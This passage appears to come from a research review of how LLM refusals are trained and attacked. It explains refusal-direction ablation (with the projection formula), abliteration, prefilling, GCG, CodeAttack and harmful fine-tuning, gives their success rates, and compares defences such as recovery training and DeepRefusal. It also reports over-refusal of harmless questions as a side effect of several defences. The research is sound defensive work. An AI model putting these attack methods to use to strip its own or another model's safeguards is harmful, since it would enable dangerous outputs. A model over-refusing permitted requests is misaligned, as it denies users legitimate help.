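Removing the refusal sentence didn't make the models easier to jailbreak on average. Removing the rationale made Mistral considerably easier to jailbreak and Llama somewhat easier. This suggests that the rationale protects against jailbreaks more than the stock opening does, at least in these two models.

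These results don't include the models trained on fifteen sentences or those trained on "Thank you for asking!", so the study doesn't test whether varied wording protects against jailbreaks. The closest evidence comes from plain harmful requests, where three of the four models did worse with varied wording than with the original sentences.

### When the scoring depends on the wording

A fixed list of refusal phrases is an especially poor way to detect refusals when training has changed their wording. Suppose two models each refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests. One always refuses with "I'm sorry, but I can't", while the other uses fifteen sentences equally often. If the list includes the stock sentence but only nine of the second model's fifteen, it will match all 95 of the first model's refusals and 57 of the second's. The measured attack success rates would be 5% and 43%, even though the models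 are equally safe.

The same error can make varied wording appear to reduce false refusals. If both models refuse 40 of 100 harmless questions, the list would match all 40 refusals from one model but only 24 from the model with varied wording. A researcher might wrongly conclude that varied wording had cut false refusals by two-fifths.

Replies without a refusal sentence are even harder to classify. When asked about blowing up a house, Llama trained on rationales alone replied that it is highly illegal and dangerous and could kill people. The reply gave no instructions, but it contained none of the usual refusal phrases. A helpful reply can also be mistaken for a refusal. Kim and Kim quote a reply to a question about shooting a goal in football in which the model apologises for having no physical abilities and then gives useful tips.

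They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a judge instead of phrase lists, with different instructions for harmful and harmless requests. For harmful requests, a reply counts as compliance if it makes any attempt to provide the information, even after an initial refusal. For harmless requests, a reply counts as a refusal if it includes any refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if it goes on to answer. The judge's labels for harmless requests agreed well with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

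Under the strict instructions, a model that says "I'm sorry" out of habit and then answers in full counts as refusing, so some of the gap between the training versions may reflect wording rather than willingness to answer. For Llama trained on rationales alone, XSTest compliance was 71% under the strict instructions and 81% under the looser ones. Having both figures for every version would help, but Kim and Kim don't give the looser one for the models trained with refusal sentences, and all the replies in their human comparison came from the rationale-only model.

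A second judge, GPT-5.1, ranked the three response types in much the same order, but the paper doesn't report GPT-5.1's scores for the fifteen sentences.

### How a shared first token could produce a refusal direction

Labunets studied what varied openings do inside a model. The work is about the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts:

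ρ = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Labunets reads these activations just before the model writes its first token. In an attack known as ablation, someone with access to the model removes the part of each activation that lies along ρ while the model is running. If h is an activation and ρ̂ is ρ scaled to length 1, the attack replaces h with

h − (h · ρ̂) ρ̂

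In many aligned models, this single change suppresses most refusals and leaves other abilities largely intact. The attack works without a particular prompt or prefilled text but requires access to the model's weights, so it is mainly a concern for models that anyone can download.

Labunets asks why refusals on so many topics depend on one direction, and suggests that repeated first tokens are part of the reason. At the model's last layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own output vector w, and the model scores a token by how well its vector matches the activation. When training teaches the model to begin a refusal with token r, the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation is

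g = −w_r + Σ p(v) w_v

where p(v) is the probability the model currently gives to token v. Moving against the gradient pushes the activation towards the output vector of r and away from the average vector of the tokens the model expected.

If every refusal in the data starts with "I", each gradient contains the same term, −w_I, so examples about topics as different as bombs, fraud and stolen passwords all push the activations partly in the same direction. Sixteen different first tokens give sixteen such terms, which usually point in different directions.

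The stable rank of the first tokens reflects this difference. It is 1 with a single opening and 16 with sixteen equally common ones. The gradients can have a different stable rank, because different words can have similar output vectors and the other term in the formula can pull all the gradients in the same direction. Experiments have to measure whether the extra variety reaches the layers that control refusal.

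### Tests without further training

Labunets took these measurements in OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct. A tiny training step towards the first token of a refusal moved the activations in a middle layer along the refusal direction. A step towards the first token of a compliant reply or of random English text moved them the opposite way. The match was only partial, because the finer structure of the changes matched less well than their average direction.

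The next test varied only the wording of the refusals. Labunets chose 80 harmful prompts for which the model's own refusals all start with "I", and paired them with short refusals that used between 1 and 16 different first tokens. Labunets then calculated the gradients that training on these pairs would have used, without training the model. The stable rank of the gradients rose overall with the number of different first tokens. In the last layer it soon levelled off, but it was about twice as high in the middle of the model, where removing the refusal direction works best. Because the prompts stayed the same, this is good evidence that wording alone can make the training signal less concentrated.

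A further test of the attack used the nine sets of WildJailbreak prompts, which range from 1 to 16 groups of first tokens. In sets with more varied openings, the model's activations spread over more directions, and removing a single direction caused a smaller increase in harmful replies but only a slightly smaller drop in refusals.

These sets differ in their prompts as well as their openings. Prompts that get varied refusals may cover more varied subjects, which alone could spread out the activations. The test also used the same model throughout, so it can't show what training on varied refusals would do.

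### Teaching a model to refuse chemistry questions

Labunets fine-tuned copies of the same model to refuse 40 chemistry questions that it would normally answer. Each copy's refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, distributed as evenly as possible. With 40 examples and 16 tokens, at least one token must appear three times, so the stable rank was 40/3, or about 13, instead of 16.

The copies might learn at different speeds, so Labunets compared them at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied openings had activations that spread over more directions, and they lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed the refusal direction.

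Labunets also followed two of the copies throughout training. The refusal rate on 40 questions fell by at most 55 percentage points (22 refusals) with eight openings and 37.5 points (15 refusals) with sixteen. The difference is notable, but seven questions in one pair of training runs is weak evidence of its true size. The attack still removed more than a third of the refusals from the more resistant copy.

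In both of these copies, the attack worked best when the model had just learned to refuse and less well after further training. Matching the copies by refusal rate still leaves them with different numbers of training steps, so some of the apparent benefit of variety could come from the amount of training. Comparing the copies over a range of refusal rates and repeating each run would help to separate the effects of variety and training.

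Because the chemistry questions were harmless, Labunets could clearly observe a model learning a new refusal. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show how varied wording affects a model's ability to recognise harm. The model had also already been through safety training, so it may have reused a refusal mechanism learned from other wording.

The method for counting refusals adds some uncertainty. Labunets used WildGuard, a classifier that other researchers had trained to detect refusals and harmful replies. It doesn't depend on a phrase list, which is an advantage here. Kim and Kim compared it with human labels on harmless questions and found a kappa of 0.60, although they used an unusually strict definition of refusal. If WildGuard detects refusals more reliably with some openings than with others, that could affect the comparison between copies.

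### What remains after removing one direction

Resistance to this attack doesn't have to mean that a model has learned to refuse in a deeper way. Imagine that a harmful prompt shifts a model's activation by c + u_r from the average for harmless prompts. The part c is shared by all refusals, while u_r depends only on the first word r. To keep the example simple, suppose all these vectors are at right angles, the word vectors have equal length, and the first words are equally common. The refusal direction is the average shift, c + ū, where ū is the average of the word vectors. Removing it leaves

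(c + u_r) − (c + ū) = u_r − ū

With one opening, u_r and ū are the same, so nothing remains after the attack. With sixteen openings, the attack still removes all of c, the part that represents refusal in general. But most of u_r survives, and it may be enough to make the model start with "Regrettably". If it does, the model will probably finish the refusal, as base models do after a prefilled refusal opening.

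Under this explanation, varied wording helps because the attacker removes an average that fits no single opening well, while the model still settles on refusal at the first token. The experiments don't rule out this mechanism, but the real one could be different. Labunets computed losses only at the first token of each reply, so the study provides no evidence on whether varied openings change what a model learns at later tokens.

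An attacker could also respond by removing more than one direction. Labunets leaves this out of scope, noting that it would be useful only if the directions worked across prompts and removing them didn't damage the model. However, the test favoured the attacker in one way, because the attacker calculated the refusal direction from the same prompts they were attacking. A direction calculated from other prompts might work less well.

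Research on different kinds of refusal suggests that some variety offers little protection even against the removal of one direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 groups of prompts that models decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information or a task the model can't do. They studied aligned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with seven to nine billion parameters. The groups' refusal directions were clearly different, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

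When Joad and colleagues pushed a model along any one of these directions, it refused more often, and the refusal rate was similar for most directions. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. Some directions led to remarks about not being human, others to short expressions of confusion or to moral objections. The researchers concluded that the different kinds of refusal share a common core, with additional features for style and subject.

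They then calculated a single direction from a mixture of all 11 groups. Removing that direction eliminated 87% of the refusals of harmful prompts in Qwen, 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Directions from individual groups were usually much less effective. So an attacker who collects a wide enough range of refusals may find a shared direction despite the variety.

Joad and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the chemistry experiment, because they studied existing models and varied the reasons for refusing, without training any models on different openings. If repeated first tokens helped create the common core in those models, more varied training data might have weakened it. Their result does show that a model can refuse in different ways and still rely on a shared mechanism that an attacker can remove.

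Counting differently worded refusals may also overstate how much a model's activations vary. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* compared 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 published attacks and found that very different texts often produced similar activations. The same could be true of refusals, which is a reason to measure the variety of activations directly, as Labunets did.

Labunets says that varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence. The evidence for even a partial defence comes from one small model and one kind of attack. The approach is still worth pursuing because developers can vary the openings with very little effort.

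Neither study prefilled replies to see whether varied wording helps a model recover from a harmful start. In the imagined example, the protection would mostly disappear under prefilling, because it depends on the model choosing its own first word. Kim and Kim have released their code, which should make such a test easier to run.

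## Changing the structure of refusals, or guarding the opening

A refusal that begins with "Regrettably" instead of "I'm sorry" still comes at the start of the reply. Developers can also teach a model to refuse later, after it has begun a harmful reply, or they can try to protect the opening because it largely determines whether the model refuses. Many experiments with these two approaches leave the wording of refusals unchanged, so they help show how much of the weakness comes from the position of refusals rather than their wording.

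### Refusing after a harmful start

Recovery examples train a model to turn from a harmful start to a refusal. As a harmless stand-in for a dangerous request, imagine that a model must never explain how to fold a paper aeroplane. The method that Qi and colleagues used would then work like this:

1. Pair the request with a full answer, "Fold the sheet in half lengthwise, then open it out", and with a refusal, "I cannot fulfill your request."
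2. Pick a random length k, say five tokens, and cut the answer there, which leaves "Fold the sheet in half".
3. Put the refusal straight after the cut, without any transition.
4. Train the model on the tokens of the refusal only. The five tokens of the answer serve as context, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

For a request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, the loss on each example is

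−ln P(r | x, h₁ … h_k)

Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests treated in this way. To keep the model's other behaviour unchanged, they mixed in ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers, and gave these 80% of the weight in the loss. The training raised the divergence from the base model late in harmful answers and made several attacks much less successful on HEx-PHI requests.

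| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG (an optimised string added to the request) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying how the model samples its tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The refusal in the paper's example starts with "I cannot fulfill your request", a typical Llama-2-7B-Chat opening. A model can therefore keep its stock phrase and still learn to recover from a harmful start.

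The model lost little general ability. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of helpfulness, its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The protection was only partial, since GCG still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests and fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make the model unsafe.

### The same refusals with and without harmful starts

The table compares the retrained model with the same model before retraining, so extra safety training of any kind might explain part of the improvement. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a better control in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They fine-tuned four aligned models on ordinary refusals, and fine-tuned fresh copies on the same data with harmful starts added. The figures are success rates for prefilling attacks.

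| Model | Before training | Ordinary refusals | Refusals after harmful starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |

Adding more refusals at the usual position hardly helped, and in Llama-2 it made prefilling about twice as successful. Moving some of the refusals almost eliminated the weakness in all four models. The training data were otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence that the position of refusals matters for prefilling.

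Xie and colleagues also wanted to protect models against removal of the refusal direction. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes that direction during training, at randomly chosen layers and token positions, while the model learns to produce a refusal anyway. In the recommended setting, this affects about a quarter of all combinations of layer and position. DeepRefusal also uses harmful starts of 20 to 25 tokens. Tests on Llama-3-8B show what each part contributes:

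| Training | Success of prefilling | Success of removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Harmful starts only | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Direction removal only | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 0.2% |

In this model, fixing one of the two weaknesses barely affected the other. Labunets's finding that varied openings make a refusal direction harder to remove therefore gives little reason to expect better resistance to prefilling. DeepRefusal protected Llama-2 less completely, and removing the direction still succeeded 36.9% of the time.

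Harmful starts did not make Llama-3-8B more likely to refuse harmless requests. On 200 prompts from two tests of false refusal, it refused 39.5% after ordinary refusal training and 20.0% after training with harmful starts. It refused 28.5% after DeepRefusal, and 49.5% when training removed the direction everywhere. DeepRefusal also lowered the model's MT-Bench score for conversation from 6.89 to 5.94 on a scale of 1 to 10. Ordinary refusal training alone lowered it to 6.27, so about two-thirds of the loss probably isn't due to DeepRefusal.

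### One word at every position

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) introduces the term "refusal position bias" for a pattern in safety data where words such as "Sorry" appear within the first few tokens of a refusal. Models trained on such data show the same pattern. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced refusal words in 480 of its replies to 800 attack prompts, and 478 of those replies had them within the first five tokens.

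The remedy in the paper, Decoupled Refusal Training, has two parts. One places a complete refusal after a random length of harmful answer, much as a recovery example does. The other trains the model to say "sorry" after every possible length of the same answer:

−Σₜ ln P("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore gives the model 200 chances to learn to stop, instead of one. The researchers fine-tuned base Llama-3-70B with each part alone and with both together, then tried six attacks.

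| Training | CompletingAttack | CodeAttack | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70.6% |
| Refusal after a random harmful start | 25.0% | 88.0% | 47.3% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 5.0% | 28.0% | 14.6% |
| Both | 4.0% | 21.5% | 8.8% |

CompletingAttack removes the formatting that separates a request from a reply, so the model treats the request as a document to continue. CodeAttack hides the request in a program that the model has to complete, and the harmful question emerges only as the model fills in the code. A model that decides at its first token whether to refuse doesn't yet have the information it needs in such a case, which is a good reason to want models to be able to refuse partway through a reply, even if nobody tampers with the opening.

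Training at every position produced much of the improvement even though it used only one word, "sorry", so repetitive wording evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning to refuse late in a reply. The finished model also didn't rely on "sorry" alone to stay safe. When the researchers prefilled its reply with a sentence that apologised and declined, followed by an offer to provide the answer after all, the model stayed safe on every request they tried.

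A refusal may come too late to be useful if the model has already given dangerous instructions. The researchers therefore rescored the replies under a stricter rule that allowed no harmful steps, and found that the model nearly always refused before giving any.

False refusals were a much bigger problem, rising on XSTest from 18.8% after ordinary training to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought them down to 18.0%, while the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The researchers tested on the remaining XSTest questions, which resemble the added ones, so the improvement might be smaller on other kinds of harmless questions.

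### Varying the harmful openings instead

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, varied the openings a model must recover from. During training they began replies with one of 86 agreeing phrases, which ranged from "Sure, here is" to headings and the start of a code block. The target was always one of the model's own usual refusals. They then tested the model with openings not used in training.

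INSEP mainly defends against removal of the refusal direction. It trains a model so that its activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along that direction, which leaves an attacker less of a difference to measure and remove. The model also practises recovering from 86 agreeing openings. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score after prefilling, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.101 without a defence, 0.062 with INSEP but without the agreeing openings, and 0.022 with full INSEP. The drop from 0.062 to 0.022 shows that practising recovery helps, but Brugere and colleagues didn't compare 86 openings with a single one, so the results don't show whether varying the openings helps.

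Their other results suggest that the two weaknesses aren't always as separate as they were in Llama-3-8B. Leaving out the agreeing openings also raised harm from 0.052 to 0.270 when the refusal direction was removed. But two older defences, ART and ReFAT, which train a model to refuse without its refusal direction, made prefilling more harmful than it was with no defence. Harm rose to 0.302 with ART and 0.528 with ReFAT.

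### Extended refusals change several things at once

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) changes the structure of refusals to defend against abliteration, the permanent removal of the refusal direction from a model's weights. GPT-4o wrote refusals for 4,289 harmful requests in a fixed order: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, then a short ethical reason. For instance, a reply to a question about forging email addresses explains what email spoofing is before it declines. The reason still comes after the refusal, as it does in many ordinary refusals.

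They fine-tuned three aligned models on these refusals and on 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers. Then they removed the direction whose removal reduced refusals the most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. The table gives refusal rates on 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Original, before and after the attack | With extended refusals, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% / 20.7% | 100% / 92.7% |
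| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% / 15.1% | 100% / 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% / 13.6% | 100% / 96.7% |

The attack lowered the original models' refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points and the retrained models' by at most 9.1. Before the attack, the retrained models scored 0.6 to 1.3 points lower than the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't measure false refusals or try prefilling.

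It is hard to tell which change protected these models. The overview delays the refusal, but it also replaces "I cannot" with words about the topic, which vary by request. The replies are also longer and give reasons. The retrained models had seen thousands of extra refusals, whereas the originals had no extra training. The extra training alone probably explains little, because after Xie and colleagues trained Llama-2 on ordinary refusals, attacks that removed the direction still succeeded 73.3% of the time.

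Adding direction removal to the controlled comparison of stock, varied and delayed refusals would help separate the effects of these changes. A fixed lead-in, such as "This question concerns a sensitive topic", would delay every refusal without varying the wording.

Even when a refusal comes later in the reply, the model may still decide to refuse before its first token. In the training data, harmful requests always lead to an overview and then a refusal, while ordinary instructions get an answer. A model could therefore learn to begin the overview because it is already going to refuse, then decline two sentences later. Comparing it with the original model token by token, on harmful and harmless questions about the same topics, would help show whether this happens.

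The attack may also have used a refusal direction measured at the wrong time. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured it while the model was reading the request, when a model trained on extended refusals is about to describe a topic rather than decline. An attacker who measured activations just before the refusal sentence might find a more useful direction. Brugere and colleagues raise the related objection that the defence has been tested against only one way of estimating the direction.

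### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

If safety depends heavily on a few tokens, a developer has only a few tokens to protect. Qi and colleagues used this idea against fine-tuning attacks. Their modified loss gives each token in the training data a weight that shrinks as the model moves away from its original predictions:

w = 2 / (1 + (P_new / P_old)^β)

Here P_old is the probability that the original aligned model gave to the token, and P_new is the probability that the model gives it now. At the start of training the two are equal and w is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. If training has made a token ten times as likely as before, its weight depends on its position in the reply. The first token has a β of 0.5 and a weight of 0.48. The second to fifth tokens have a β of 2, so the weight falls to about 0.02 and learning there almost stops. Every later token has a β of 0.1 and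 a weight of 0.89.

In the following results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first two rows are attacks and the last two are harmless uses. The success rates are for harmful requests made after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Samsum (summaries) | 23.4% | 3.2% |
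| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The model learned to summarise almost as well under the constraint, but its accuracy on the maths problems was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Gemma showed no such loss. Constraining five positions preserved most of the model's safety, which is also some of the clearest evidence that its safety depended on those positions.

The method requires control over the training. A company that lets customers fine-tune models on its own servers could impose it, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. Defences built into the weights haven't solved that problem either. When Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmful data for 100 steps, all seven defences they tested left its harm score within about 0.07 of the undefended model's.

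### Forcing a familiar first token

In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the shallow pattern as a defence that needs no training. They collect refusals from an aligned model and count how often each first token appears. They then draw the first token of every reply, to harmless as well as harmful requests, in proportion to those counts, and let the model write the rest. The token is usually "I", which blocks an opening such as "Sure" but can still begin either a refusal or a helpful answer.

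In the refusals they collected from newer models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2), the first token was always "I". By that measure, refusals have not become more varied since 2024. But the counts cover only the first token of replies chosen because they were refusals, so they don't show whether whole phrases such as "I cannot" are as common as before.

On Vicuna-7B, forcing the first token reduced the success rate of the GCG attack from 98% to 0% and that of PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, from 88% to 6%. ReNeLLM, which places the request inside another task, still succeeded 46% of the time, down from 100%. Gu and colleagues scored success with a list of refusal phrases, which is risky because their method changes how replies open. They also had people check 50 replies per model that the list had marked harmless, and the people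 agreed every time.

The defence increased Llama-2's response time by about 2%. Gu and colleagues describe its effect on other tasks as extremely marginal, which is fair for maths but not for programming. Qwen2.5-7B's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, fell from 72.0% to 63.4%. Gemma-2-9B refused 20.8% of harmless XSTest questions, up from 12.0%.

This defence works partly because refusals are uniform. A small sample is enough to find the trigger token, and the same token works for almost any harmful request. Training on many different openings would spread refusals over more first tokens, some of which might also commonly start compliant answers. A developer who varied refusal wording for other reasons could therefore make a trigger token less reliable. The defence also does nothing against an attacker who can write the first token, so Gu and colleagues suggest combining it with protection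 at later positions where the extra computation is acceptable.

### Making the decision explicit

*ShallowDefend* gives the best case for keeping an early decision. Its model first assesses what the user wants, then writes a label such as "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and only then replies. During training, the model earns a reward if its final label is right for the conversation and a reply follows. Because the label is visible, a simple program can check it, and no judge model is needed. If no reply were required, a model could earn the reward by writing "REFUSE" and stopping.

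The label also influences the reply. When the researchers forced it to "REFUSE", every reply was safe, even before training. A company could use such a label to record decisions, pass difficult cases to another system or override a mistake before any harmful text appears. Recovery training offers no comparable place to check or correct the decision.

The researchers tested the method on attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. With the simple reward, the average share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. Only about six points of that gain came from the instructions to assess and decide, and the rest came from the training. But false refusals also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest and from 30.0% to 54.4% on a second test, XSB. The harmless half of the training data consisted of ordinary conversations. Adding harmless questions that sound dangerous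 might reduce these refusals, as it did for Decoupled Refusal Training.

An explicit label protects a model only while the developer controls the label. If changing it to "REFUSE" can make the model refuse, an attacker who can prefill "COMPLY" may be able to make the model comply.

### Where the opening is when a model reasons or helps in part

In *ShallowDefend*'s format, every output starts with the heading "Assessment", so the first token doesn't indicate whether the model will refuse. The model decides later, and then starts its reply to the user. A measurement over the first five tokens would therefore describe the heading, and a constraint on those tokens would protect very little. For models that reason before they answer, researchers need to specify whether "first tokens" refers to the start of the reasoning, the point of decision or the start of the visible reply, and which of these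 an attacker can prefill.

One version of *ShallowDefend* allows a third label, "SAFE-REDIRECT", for replies that turn a harmful request towards something safe without flatly refusing. This version can't use the simple reward, which checks only the label, because refusing and redirecting are both acceptable responses to a harmful conversation, so there is no single correct label. It needs a judge to read the reply itself.

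Suppose someone asks how to open a neighbour's lock. A safe partial answer could explain how locks work and suggest calling a locksmith, while a harmful one could begin with the same explanation and then describe the tools and technique. The two might share their first fifty tokens. The safe answer is safe because it leaves out certain details, and a model has to decide whether to include them at several points in the reply. In Young's terms, the harm horizon comes later in such replies, so training that scores whole replies for harm should also teach the model something at later positions.
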